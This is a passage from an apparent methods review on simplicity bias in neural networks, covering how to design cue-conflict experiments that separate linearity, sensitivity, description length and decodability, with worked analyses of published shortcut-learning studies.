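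The data still show that at least one of the measures matters. The sum of the two effects is 1.0, with a standard error of only 0.16, but the difference between them has a standard error of 1.0, so we can't tell from the regression whether the effect belongs to one measure, the other or both. Recovering the original precision by adding more cues of the same kind would take about 410 of them.

Adding different cues takes far fewer resources. In the table below, each of the 40 cues is either simple or complex on each measure, and about half the cues are simple on any given measure.

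| Cues on which the two measures disagree | Correlation | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |

Majority and XOR are both cues on which linearity and sensitivity disagree. Two such pairs in a library of 40 remove most of the inflation, and five remove nearly all of it. *The Design–Model Loop*, a set of course notes, gives a similar example from cognitive modelling. Two parameters of a simulated game player could not be separated while its opponent kept to one strategy. Having the opponent reverse its strategy partway through solved the problem.

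Correlation between the measures also makes noisy scores misleading. Suppose only decodability affects the strengths, description length has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and 30 per cent of the variance in the probe scores is noise. The regression then estimates a standardised effect of 0.37 for decodability and 0.62 for description length. This happens because description length has no measurement noise, so it tracks true decodability better than the probe scores do. Averaging the probe scores over more initialisations and including dissociating pairs both reduce the problem.

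The measures also need a common scale. Among the five rules on fifteen bits in the earlier table, average sensitivity runs from 1 to 15 and description length from 0 to about 186 bits. Suppose each extra unit of sensitivity lowers a cue's strength by 0.3 and each extra bit of description lowers it by 0.02. If the standard deviations are 3 for sensitivity and 60 bits for description length, an increase of one standard deviation lowers the cue's strength by 0.9 for sensitivity and by 1.2 for length. Length then has the larger effect, even though its effect per unit is one fifteenth that of sensitivity.

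Standardising means subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference in that measure. Signs can conveniently be reversed where necessary so that higher always means simpler. Standardised effects are comparable only within one library, because adding a few arbitrary threshold rules at 186 bits each would increase the spread of description lengths, and therefore the standardised effect of length, even if the networks had not changed.

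### Searching for the most informative pairs

A library of 2,000 cues contains about two million pairs. The experimenter can score every cue in advance, so networks need to be trained only on the pairs that look worth testing. Researchers in psychology and vision science have developed several methods for choosing experiments that separate rival models, and each method has a version for cue pairs.

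Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, choose the experiment whose result should most reduce uncertainty about which model is true. Writing H for uncertainty in bits, M for the true model and Y for the result, they maximise

H(M) − H(M given Y).

With cue pairs, each model is a hypothesis about which measure governs adoption, and Y is the cue the network adopts. If the four measures start out equally likely, H(M) is 2 bits. Pairs of each kind then provide this much information per run:

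| Pattern | No noise | Favoured cue adopted in 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two against two | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Three against one | 0.81 bits | 0.21 bits |
| All agree | 0 | 0 |

If each run yields 0.28 bits, identifying the measure will typically take eight runs or more instead of two. The formula works for more than two models at once, so the experimenter can also include mixtures, such as a model in which linearity and sensitivity count equally.

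Choosing an optimal design is circular because it usually requires already knowing which model is true and what its parameters are. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* calls this the crucial problem. A common workaround is to proceed in stages, updating the probabilities after each result and using them to choose the next experiment. Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Better data with fewer participants and trials*, simulated a memory experiment to compare two formulas for forgetting. When they chose each delay before the memory test this way, the true formula's probability exceeded 0.95 after three stages. With random delays, it took six stages to reach 0.90.

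Results with people were less clear. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung compared three forgetting formulas in four experiments with five participants each. Two experiments favoured a power law, with probabilities of 0.89 and above 0.99. In the other two, no formula had a final probability above 0.53, and the power law had the lowest. The participants had remembered very different amounts. Networks with different seeds or architectures could differ in the same way, so it would be unwise to choose all the later pairs based on the first few runs.

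Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, use a simpler rule to compare image-recognition networks as models of human vision. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels until one network confidently classifies the image as a 7 and another as a 3. A person who then looks at the image can't agree with both, so the answer is evidence against at least one of the networks. For two measures and two cues, their score reduces to

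controversy = the smaller of p(A, i) and p(B, j),

where p(A, i) is the probability that measure A assigns to the adoption of cue i, and p(B, j) is the probability that measure B assigns to the adoption of cue j. Suppose linearity gives majority a 95 per cent chance and sensitivity gives XOR 60 per cent. The pair scores 0.60. A pair with 75 per cent on each side scores 0.75 and is the better test, because both measures make a definite prediction. To obtain these probabilities, the experimenter has to assume how quickly a difference in scores turns into a preference, for example by putting standardised differences into the Bradley-Terry formula.

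Rules on bits can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, but the experimenter can search a library of rules, or change a truth table two entries at a time, so that it stays balanced, and keep the changes that raise the score. Golan and colleagues also found that when both models were ordinary classifiers, the images often looked meaningless to people, and people's responses counted against both models. The equivalent result for cue pairs is a network that blends the two cues or follows a third.

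They regard the information-based method as ideal but use their own score because the ideal one is hard to compute for complex vision models. This is mostly not a problem for cue pairs. The library is finite, and there are only a few hypotheses and two possible outcomes, so a computer can calculate the expected information for every pair directly.

Maximum differentiation holds one model's output fixed while changing the other's as much as possible. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) introduced it in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare models of perception. In one of their demonstrations, the images all have the same average squared pixel error but score as high or as low as possible on a second measure of image quality. If people see a clear difference between the two extremes, pixel error can't fully explain how they judge quality.

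To separate two measures, the cues in a pair need to match on one and differ on the other. In seven-bit blocks, the parity of three named bits and the parity of four named bits each take 5.1 bits to specify, because there are 35 ways to choose either three or four bits from seven. Their sensitivities are 3 and 4, and linear regression detects no signal in either. Description length in this code therefore predicts no preference between them. Their formula lengths do differ, because joining four bits takes one more operator than joining three.

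The experimenter can also fix sensitivity and vary the length of the rule's description. One rule on four named bits outputs a XOR b if a equals d, and a XOR c otherwise. Its sensitivity is 2 on every input, the same as two-bit XOR, but in fifteen-bit blocks it takes 14.0 bits to specify, against 6.7 for XOR. Linear regression explains none of the variance in either rule, though the best linear classifier is right on 69 per cent of inputs for the longer rule and 75 per cent for XOR. If networks consistently adopt XOR over the longer rule, sensitivity can't be the reason.

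When the candidates already exist, the experimenter can select pairs instead of constructing them. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) searches a database of nearly 95,000 distorted images for the pairs that most strongly test 16 image quality models. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) searches a large unlabelled collection for the images on which classifiers disagree most. A library of scored cues suits this kind of selection.

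Searching for pairs on which the measures disagree tends to select cues that one estimator has scored badly. Lempel-Ziv compression misses some kinds of structure, so a search for rules with long descriptions and low sensitivity could select tables whose true descriptions are short. Rescoring the chosen pairs with a second estimator catches many of these errors.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends simulating the chosen experiment before running it, to check that the analysis can recover the model that generated the data. For cue pairs, the experimenter can simulate networks whose choices follow known weights, such as 3, 5, 5 and 2, generate results for every planned contest and run the regression. If the regression returns the wrong weights, the experimenter needs to change the set of pairs before training real networks.

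### A regression on quantifier meanings

The closest precedent comes from linguistics, where researchers used regression to compare ease of learning with description length. They wanted to explain why quantifiers such as "most" and "few" tend to be monotone. "Many" is monotone, but "an even number of" is not. With "many", replacing the violin with something more general never makes a true sentence false, so "many students play the violin" implies "many students play an instrument".

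The first experiments used a few contrasting pairs. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes one in which LSTMs learned "at least 4" alongside "at least 6 or at most 2", each under an invented name. Over thirty runs, the networks regularly learned "at least 4", the monotone meaning, faster. But two or three hand-picked meanings might not represent the rest, so Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) used a grammar to generate a much wider range. They measured ease of learning by the area under the loss curve over a fixed amount of training, and found that more monotone quantifiers were easier to learn.

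This study treated monotonicity as a matter of degree. A quantifier's score is how much uncertainty about it disappears once one knows the closest monotone quantifier that includes it. For "between 3 and 5", the closest such quantifier is "at least 3".

Van de Pol and colleagues had found that monotone quantifiers have shorter descriptions on average, so languages might favour them because they are simple to represent rather than easy to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore used both description length and ease of learning to predict each quantifier's degree of monotonicity. Ease of learning had a much stronger effect. Adding it to a regression that already contained description length explained significantly more of the variation, while doing the reverse explained very little more. They describe this comparison without reporting coefficients.

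The result shows that two correlated measures of simplicity can give different results across a large sample of rules. It doesn't show which measure predicts cue adoption, because the outcome studied is a property that the words of human languages share. No network in the study had to choose between two quantifiers that both fitted its training data.

Showing that a rule is easy to learn also doesn't identify which property makes it easy. "At least 4" needs one cut-off on a count, and "at least 6 or at most 2" needs two, so linearity could explain the difference in the original pair. The same two researchers controlled for this in a study of artificial colour vocabularies. Networks learned a vocabulary better when its categories were convex, meaning that any colour between two shades of "blue" is also "blue". The effect held after accounting for how well straight boundaries separated the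 categories.

The weak result for description length may partly reflect the grammar used to measure it. If the grammar's operators differ from the relevant ones, its lengths are noisy measures of the relevant lengths, and the regression will assign their effect to a correlated measure with less noise. Imel, Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) describe software that finds the shortest expression for a meaning in any grammar the user supplies, so researchers could repeat the regression with lengths from several grammars.

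Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik now call for a "dissociation design", because the factors that might explain such patterns are correlated. They count a factor as sufficient if it alone separates real languages from unattested ones, and as necessary if a model containing only the other factors makes wrong predictions. They also want researchers to fix the set of unattested languages in advance, so that researchers can't adjust it until they get the result they expected.

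Both tests also apply to cue adoption. A measure is sufficient if it predicts the outcomes of held-out contests as well as all four measures together, and necessary if the predictions get worse when the experimenter removes it. The experimenter has to fix the cue library before training for the same reason. In the regression, cue strength replaces monotonicity, and ease of learning is measured from the learning curves of the single-cue controls. The experimenter should fit the model with and without ease of learning, because linearity might affect adoption only by making a cue faster to learn. If so, the coefficient for linearity would shrink towards zero once ease of learning was included.

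## How far image and synthetic-feature studies separate the measures

Four studies published between 2020 and 2023 supply much of the evidence that networks adopt simpler cues. None of them were designed to compare measures of simplicity, but one can score their cues afterwards, and a few of their datasets separate some of the measures.

### A linear cue against slabs

Shah and colleagues built inputs from 50 numbers, each of which predicts the label by itself. On a linear coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1. On a slab coordinate, the classes alternate along the line. In a 5-slab, for example, class −1 occupies the middle and two outermost intervals, and class +1 occupies the two in between. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers, so no single input value is a cue.

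In one dataset, networks could predict the label from either a linear coordinate or any of 49 5-slabs. Shuffling the linear coordinate between inputs reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slabs had no effect. The result was the same with 249 slabs. Shah and colleagues also found it in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. On a similar dataset with 7-slabs, changing the optimiser, activation function, dropout or scale of the starting weights didn't alter the result.

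Networks relied on the linear cue even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, 10 per cent of the linear cue's values were near zero and uninformative, so it was right 95 per cent of the time, while the 49 competing 7-slab cues were always right. The networks scored about 95 per cent on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear coordinate was shuffled. Networks trained on the 7-slabs alone learned them perfectly.

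This is a strong preference, but the linear cue is simpler in every way that the construction allows one to calculate:

| Score | Linear | 5-slab | 7-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces in the boundary | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Best linear classifier | 100% | 68.75% | 62.5% |
| Variance explained by regression | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Points that a shift of 0.15 can flip | 6% | 39% | 85% |

The last row is a version of sensitivity for continuous inputs. It counts the points within 0.15 of a boundary, assuming that each boundary runs halfway between two neighbouring intervals. The linear cue also has the shortest description, because it needs one cut-off and the slabs need four or six. Decodability is the only measure that requires an experiment. Random hidden units respond fairly smoothly to their inputs, so a probe would probably reproduce one change of sign more easily than four. The pattern of predictions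 for this pair is the same as for colour against shape.

A theorem in the same paper does separate two of the measures. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear coordinate and a 3-slab, ends up with far larger weights on the linear one. The likely reason is that the slab coordinate averages zero in both classes, so it is uncorrelated with the label and the first updates barely change its weights.

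They add that the result holds when the two classes are much closer together on the linear coordinate than on the slab. Suppose the classes are at −0.1 and 0.1 on the linear coordinate, and at 0 and ±1 on the slab. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 then flips the linear cue on 31 per cent of inputs and the slab cue on about 1 per cent. If the network still adopts the linear cue, sensitivity to noise has predicted the wrong cue.

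The image version, which paired handwritten zeros with photographs of cars and ones with photographs of trucks, is harder to score. Four standard image networks used only the digits, as they did with two other pairings of digits and photographs. A weighted sum of pixels separates zeros from ones almost perfectly, so the digits are much simpler than the photographs when measured by linearity. Description length in a fixed language can't be calculated for the photographs, because nobody can write down the rule that tells a truck from a car. The single-cue control showed that the photographs are also somewhat harder to learn.

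Later work has qualified the claim that networks ignore the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reuses the dataset and treats the top ranks in a spectral analysis of the network as the network's most important features. By that criterion, networks are generally sensitive to the photographs. The original result can still hold if the networks represent the photographs without using them to determine the output. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticizes the older measures, including the linearity of the decision boundary, for relying on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency.

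### Five slabs against seven

One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has no linear cue. It contains one 5-slab cue and 49 7-slab cues, and networks again used only the simpler 5-slab cue. Linear regression can't predict the label from either kind of cue, because each slab pattern is symmetrical around zero. The slab probabilities also give both classes the same variance, so the square of the coordinate carries no signal either.

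That holds linearity roughly constant, since the best linear classifier is right on 68.75 per cent of inputs for the 5-slab and 62.5 per cent for the 7-slab. The best linear classifier also scores 68.75 per cent on four-bit parity, because the five intervals occur exactly as often as four random bits contain zero, one, two, three or four 1s, and the label is +1 when that count is odd.

The 5-slab is also less sensitive than the 7-slab, and its description is shorter if it lists the cut-offs. But the intervals are evenly spaced, so a language with operators for rounding and parity can describe both cues with the same rule: divide the coordinate by the spacing (0.44 for the 5-slab, 0.31 for the 7-slab), round to the nearest whole number, and answer +1 if the result is odd. The two descriptions are then equally long, so description length predicts no preference.

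Shah and colleagues also tested what networks do when cues really are tied. In a dataset made up entirely of 5-slabs, separately trained networks relied on different slabs. If the 5-slab and the 49 7-slabs were tied in the same way, networks should usually have picked a 7-slab, but they never did. Description length in the language with rounding therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this result doesn't rule out description length as a list of cut-offs.

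The pair of features that comes closest to separating the measures is in an appendix on robustness. The dataset there has ten 5-slabs, with gaps of only 0.1 between their intervals, and ten 7-slabs, with gaps of 0.3. A shift of 0.1 can flip 29 per cent of the points on a 5-slab and none on a 7-slab. The 7-slabs are therefore less sensitive to small changes, although they have more linear pieces and more cut-offs.

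Shah and colleagues then used adversarial training, which changes each training input slightly in the way that most increases the network's error. This should favour the cue that small changes can't flip. But the networks relied only on the 5-slabs whenever training succeeded, and they learned nothing when the changes were larger.

Sensitivity to small changes predicted the wrong cue here. At best, this pair of cues separates sensitivity from linearity, description length and decodability, so the result can't distinguish among those three. The sensitivity ranking also depends on the size of the change, because a shift of 0.2 can flip the label of every point on a 7-slab and 88 per cent of those on a 5-slab.

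### Decodability before training

Hermann and Lampinen tested how easily shape, colour and texture could be decoded from untrained networks, using images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, so the order from the untrained networks held in both pairings. In some layers, the less decodable property of the pair became harder to decode than before training.

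Two correct predictions are limited evidence, and the outcome was what the networks represented, which may not be what they used to answer.

Conflicts between shape and texture are more useful than conflicts between colour and shape, which can't separate decodability from linearity. Shapes and textures appeared at random positions and rotations, so a weighted sum of pixels probably can't identify either well, except through differences in overall brightness. If so, linearity predicts roughly a tie and decodability predicts shape, which the networks came to represent. But nobody has scored these shapes and textures on description length or sensitivity, and either measure could also predict shape.

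A second experiment measured which cue networks used. The inputs were strings of 32 bits, with a linear cue in the first half and an XOR cue in the second. The XOR cue gave the right label 90 per cent of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the reliability of the linear cue from 50 to 100 per cent. At 50 per cent the linear cue is useless, so that condition works as a single-cue control, and networks used XOR. When the linear cue reached 80 per cent, networks relied more on it than on XOR, although XOR was more reliable.

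A probe on the untrained networks decoded the linear cue with about 75 per cent accuracy and XOR at chance, so decodability and linearity made the same prediction. If the linear cue depends on one bit, as in a later study by the same group, it also has a sensitivity of 1, compared with 2 for XOR, and takes 4 bits to specify, compared with 6.9. The networks were trained on only 256 examples, which also favours a cue they can learn from little data.

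None of these pairs matches a linear cue against a nonlinear cue that is easier to decode. In an untrained fully connected network, linear cues are usually the easiest to decode, so separating the two measures usually requires pretraining the network on the nonlinear cue.

Shah and colleagues ran a version of that experiment. They took a network that classified its inputs by 7-slabs alone and blended its weights with those of a random network. They then replaced a slab that the network ignored with a linear coordinate, and trained the blend on the new data. When the original network made up half of the blend or less, the blend relied only on the linear cue after training. Even with no random weights mixed in, the network came to rely somewhat on the linear cue.

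The 7-slab cue was presumably easy to decode from the starting weights, since the network was using it to answer. A head start in decodability therefore reduced the preference for the linear cue but did not remove it. A firmer conclusion would require knowing how well a probe could read the linear coordinate from the same weights.

In the follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between cues by training networks to report both through separate outputs. The easy cue was a single bit, and the hard cue was the parity of four other bits. Networks learned both perfectly, but the easy cue accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard cue first narrowed the gap without closing it.

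The gap did close when Lampinen and colleagues combined that training order with a broader test, which counted every pattern of activity related to the four parity bits. They suggest this is because a network can compute a nonlinear rule in several ways that aren't equivalent. For example, it can build XOR from AND and OR, or from two detectors, one for each input pattern whose answer is 1. A probe for the final answer misses much of this intermediate work. The review *Representation biases* (2025) also concludes that learning order doesn't fully explain the difference.

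This adds a warning about probes but does not test the measures against each other. Lampinen and colleagues describe the parity as harder by "a variety of overlapping measures", including the network size, number of updates and amount of data it requires.

### Four cues in one order

Scimeca and colleagues set four cues against each other: an object's colour, scale, shape and orientation. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer. All three classified objects almost entirely by colour. In the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other three cues was at chance, so their results can't be used to rank scale, shape and orientation. In ResNet20, the full order was colour, scale, shape, orientation. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the dominant cue and the order of the rest stayed the same.

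They explained the order by description length, which they estimated from the smallest ResNet that could fit each cue with less than 1 per cent error:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

None of the networks they tried could fit orientation, so its figure is only a lower limit.

Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. The match is good evidence that something measured by network size is related to preference, but it doesn't favour description length over its rivals, because they predict much the same order. Colour is linear in the pixels, and scale is nearly linear, since a larger object lights up more pixels. Shape and orientation are not linear. Changing an object's colour changes most of its pixels, changing its scale changes a ring around its edge, and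 rotating it slightly changes only scattered pixels along the edge. Colour is also easier to decode than shape.

Four cues make six pairs, but if every measure ranks the cues in the same order, the measures all make the same prediction for each pair, so no pair can separate them. A regression wouldn't separate them either, because it would have to estimate a constant and four coefficients from only four data points, one per cue.

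Network size also depends partly on how easily training finds a solution, and difficulty in training could equally be why ResNet20 avoids a cue.

Scimeca and colleagues link description length to preference through a theorem about random parameters. The probability that a network with random parameters computes a function f is at most about

2^(−a × K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the description length of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. This is an upper limit. It implies that functions with long descriptions are rare, but a function with a short description can be rare too.

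They also estimated directly how much of the parameter space leads to each cue. Starting from a network that followed one cue, they moved its parameters a certain distance in a random direction, retrained it on the diagonal set and checked whether it returned to the same cue. Networks that followed colour still returned to it after the largest moves, followed by those that followed shape, scale and orientation. The preferences and the network sizes both put scale ahead of shape, so network size correctly predicted the preference on the only pair where the two estimates disagree, while this measure of abundance did not. Marty and colleagues have since tested description length more directly by varying the amount of training data.

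### Amplifying a cue without changing its rule

In the scaling experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the cue that a network adopts changes while both rules stay the same. Each example has two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, and each cue answers with the sign of its number. The network sees neither number directly. It receives 100 values, given by

x = α₁ w₁ z₁ + α₂ w₂ z₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions of length 1, and α₁ and α₂ are the amplification factors. Multiplying α₁ by 64 makes the first cue 64 times larger in the input without changing its answer on any example.

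In the main experiments, eight-layer networks were trained on 3,200 examples, with ten runs per setting. At an amplification ratio of 64, networks were biased towards the larger cue even when it was right 85 per cent of the time and the other cue was right 90 per cent of the time, and deeper networks were more biased.

Amplifying a cue does not change linearity, since a weighted sum of the 100 values still recovers either cue exactly. It also does not change the length of the rule in a fixed language. Under either measure, equally reliable cues should therefore remain tied at any amplification. But networks prefer the larger of two equally reliable cues, so neither measure fully explains cue choice.

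Sensitivity to noise does change. Suppose someone adds independent random noise with standard deviation τ to each of the 100 values. The probability that this flips a cue with hidden number z is

Φ(−α|z| / τ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Averaging over the examples in a dataset where the cue is right 90 per cent of the time, with τ = 1, noise flips an unamplified cue on about 15 per cent of inputs. With α = 64, it flips the cue on 0.2 per cent. Decodability probably changes too. The hidden units of an untrained network respond mainly to the larger signal, so a probe with limited training should read it more easily. Amplification therefore separates linearity and description length from noise sensitivity and decodability, but doesn't separate the last two from each other.

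One could object that description length does change, because a network has to cancel out the larger cue to recover the smaller one, and this requires precise weights. At a ratio of 64, the same rounding error in a weight lets through 64 times as much of the larger cue, so each weight needs about six more bits. A code that counts the precision of the weights would include these extra bits, but a formula for the rule would not. The result counts against description length in a fixed language, but may be compatible with description length measured on the network's own parameters.

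The same manipulation would be more informative on bit strings. If an experimenter codes the XOR block as +4 and −4 and the majority block as +1 and −1, the number of single-bit changes that flip each cue stays the same. Linearity, formula length and average sensitivity would then be constant, so a change in adoption would have to come from decodability, ease of learning or the size of the signal.

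Hermann and colleagues also compared linear networks, whose hidden units have no activation function, with ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs. On the same data, the linear networks showed much less bias towards the amplified cue. This suggests that noise sensitivity doesn't fully explain the bias. It depends only on the rule and the inputs, which were the same for both kinds of network, so it can't predict a difference between them. A score that depends on the network, such as decodability, might predict the difference, but Hermann and colleagues didn't measure decodability.

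Their other manipulation, nesting, separates the measures less. It passes a cue through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input, and networks preferred the cue that had passed through fewer layers. Each extra layer mixes 100 values through a random rotation, which takes 4,950 numbers to specify, and then applies a steep nonlinear function. A cue with more layers therefore needs a longer description, is less linear, and is almost certainly harder to decode, so most of the measures make the same prediction.

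In images, the experimenters amplified a cue by enlarging it. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each predicted the label. As in Wolff and Wolff's experiments, when the two colours were equally reliable, the network, a ResNet-18, relied more on the colour of the larger object. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. Averaging over four times as many pixels halves the effect of random noise on the measured colour, so this experiment also confounds size with noise sensitivity. In photographs of birds, networks relied more on the bird when the experimenters enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey.

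### The kernel explanation

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain the contrast between linear and ReLU networks. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, it stays nearly constant during training, so learning becomes a regression that can be analysed mathematically.

They prove that amplification has no effect on the balance between cues in a linear network. In a ReLU network with two layers, the balance tips towards the cue with the larger value of

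α × μ,

where μ is the average distance of the cue's hidden number from zero on the correct side. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, amplifying the less reliable cue by a factor of 1.24 is enough to reverse the preference.

The formula predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the hidden numbers vary very little within each class. Also, the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of reliance, and the first eight derivatives are zero.

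The 2026 extension is by Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They drop the assumption of small variation and find that linear networks can be biased as well. Their data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which a shortcut cue gives the right label. When the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the weight that a fully trained linear network puts on a cluster's direction is

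πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its distance from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters.

For example, two clusters with m = 1 might contain 45 per cent and 5 per cent of the data. If v is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the more common cluster has about five times as much influence. If v is 0.001, their weights are 1.00 and 0.98, so a cluster's frequency hardly affects its influence.

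Lim and colleagues vary how common a cue is, while Hermann and colleagues vary how large it is by amplifying it, so their results don't contradict each other. Amplification multiplies a cue's signal and its random variation by the same factor, which a linear network fitted by least squares can cancel exactly by shrinking the cue's weight.

The same analysis is also relevant to noise sensitivity. One explanation of shortcut learning is that training maximises the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, and a cue with a large margin is hard for noise to flip. Lim and colleagues analyse a training method that controls the margin by penalising large outputs. They prove that even with a very strong penalty, a linear network keeps the bias it would have under squared-error training, so maximising the margin can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

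They also propose a score, which can be calculated for real data, that measures how closely a set of labels aligns with the patterns the kernel learns fastest. On images of digits with a patch in the corner, the score for the patch rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven. Calculating this score before training would usefully complement probe accuracy in a cue-conflict experiment.

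On photographs of birds and celebrities, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on test images, so the comparison can't show that the score would have predicted which cue the network adopted.

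## Studies that set sensitivity against sparsity, degree or description length

Most of the evidence on sensitivity concerns what networks can learn, or what they compute before training, and involves no competition between cues. In *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2024) made two cues compete in a synthetic task built to separate sensitivity from sparsity, meaning how few tokens a rule depends on. The conference version, *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025), reports the same experiment and numbers.

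### A few decisive tokens against many weak ones

Each input is a sequence of tokens with a label of + or −. To generate one, the experimenters:

1. pick the label at random
2. insert one or more copies of that label's "sparse" token, of which each label has only one
3. insert several "frequent" tokens, most of them from a pool belonging to the correct label and the rest from the other label's pool
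4. fill the remaining positions with irrelevant tokens.

The network is a single attention layer with a linear readout. It can predict every label either from the sparse token or from a vote among the frequent ones. In the off-diagonal test, the experimenters replace the sparse tokens with those of the opposite label and leave the frequent tokens unchanged.

Sensitivity here is the share of single-token replacements that change the answer, with the new token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Two settings reverse which rule is less sensitive:

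| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the sparse token | 3 | 1 |
| Frequent tokens for and against the label | 3 and 2 | 12 and 5 |
| Size of each label's frequent pool | 16 | 20 |
| Sensitivity of the sparse rule | 0 | 0.0339 |
| Sensitivity of the frequent rule | 0.2878 | 0 |
| Rule the network adopted | sparse | frequent |

With three copies of the sparse token, replacing one leaves two, so no single replacement changes the sparse rule's answer, but a single replacement can reverse a vote of 3 to 2. In the second setting, the sparse rule depends on one token, while no single replacement can reverse a lead of 12 to 5.

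In the first setting, accuracy on the off-diagonal test fell to zero, so the network was following the sparse tokens completely. In the second, accuracy stayed high, and the attention and readout weights shifted from the sparse tokens to the frequent ones.

A preference for sparsity can't explain the switch. The sparse rule depends on two kinds of token in both settings, and the frequent rule depends on 32 in the first and 40 in the second, so sparsity predicts the same choice both times.

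Vasudeva and colleagues didn't score the rules on the other measures, but some of the scores follow from the construction. Both rules are linear, since subtracting the count of one label's tokens from the count of the other's reproduces either rule exactly. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a linear cue competes with a less sensitive one. Description length depends on the language used to describe the rules. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, for example, it takes about 11 bits to name the two sparse tokens and about 70 to list the two pools of twenty. The sparse rule is shorter under that code in both settings, which doesn't match the result in the second. A language with words for the two pools would make the rules about equally long. Measuring decodability would require a probe. The rules' ranking on decodability may well have switched along with their ranking on sensitivity,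 since a probe should read a lead of seven tokens more easily than a single token.

The cue with the larger signal also switched between the two settings. With small starting weights, attention is nearly uniform, and the network starts out close to a weighted sum of token counts. The first training step on such a sum changes each token's weight in proportion to how strongly its count tracks the label. After that step in the first setting, the sparse tokens contribute 144 times as much to the output as the frequent ones. In the second setting, the frequent tokens contribute 2.45 times as much as the sparse ones. An explanation based on which cue the network learns first therefore predicts both results without using sensitivity.

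Other settings of the same task would separate these explanations. With one sparse token, a frequent vote of 4 to 1 and pools of sixteen, no single replacement can change the vote's outcome, so sensitivity favours the frequent rule. But the first training step favours the sparse token by 16 to 9, because sixteen kinds of token share the frequent signal.

### Parity is short but sensitive

Parity separates description length from sensitivity more sharply than any rule in that task, provided the language has a word for it.

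In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra and colleagues measured how often transformers and LSTMs with random weights compute parity. An LSTM reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Among 10 million random LSTMs tested on five-bit strings, about 1 in 30,000 computed parity, whereas filling in the truth table by coin flips would produce it once in 4.3 billion tries. None of 10 million random transformers computed parity, which puts its frequency below about 1 in 3.3 million with 95 per cent confidence. That is at least a hundred times lower than its frequency among the LSTMs.

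The weights in that sample were spread evenly between −10 and 10, which is not the usual way to start training. With ordinary starting weights, both architectures mostly compute low-sensitivity rules, though transformers still have lower average sensitivity.

Training on 30,000 strings of forty bits gave a similar contrast. The researchers trained both architectures on the parity of the whole string and, separately, on the parity of four of its bits:

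| Rule | Average sensitivity | Bits to pick out the rule | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all forty bits | 40 | 0 | struggled | learned it |
| Parity of four named bits | 4 | 16.5 | learned it | memorised the training data |

The transformers did better on the less sensitive rule, and the LSTMs did better on the shorter one. Any measure that ignores the learner ranks the two rules the same way for both architectures, so it must be wrong about one of them. Decodability and prequential code length can rank the rules differently for each architecture because they depend on the network.

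The transformer column doesn't separate sensitivity from the other measures either. The four-bit parity also has a lower degree than the full parity (4 against 40), and the best linear classifier matches it on 69 per cent of strings, compared with about 56 per cent for the full parity.

Description length could still account for both columns if it were measured in a different language for each architecture. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest something close to this. Theorists often model recurrent networks as finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read. Full parity needs two states, while the four-bit version needs many more because the machine must track its position. Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the four-bit version is easier to represent in the circuits used to model transformers.

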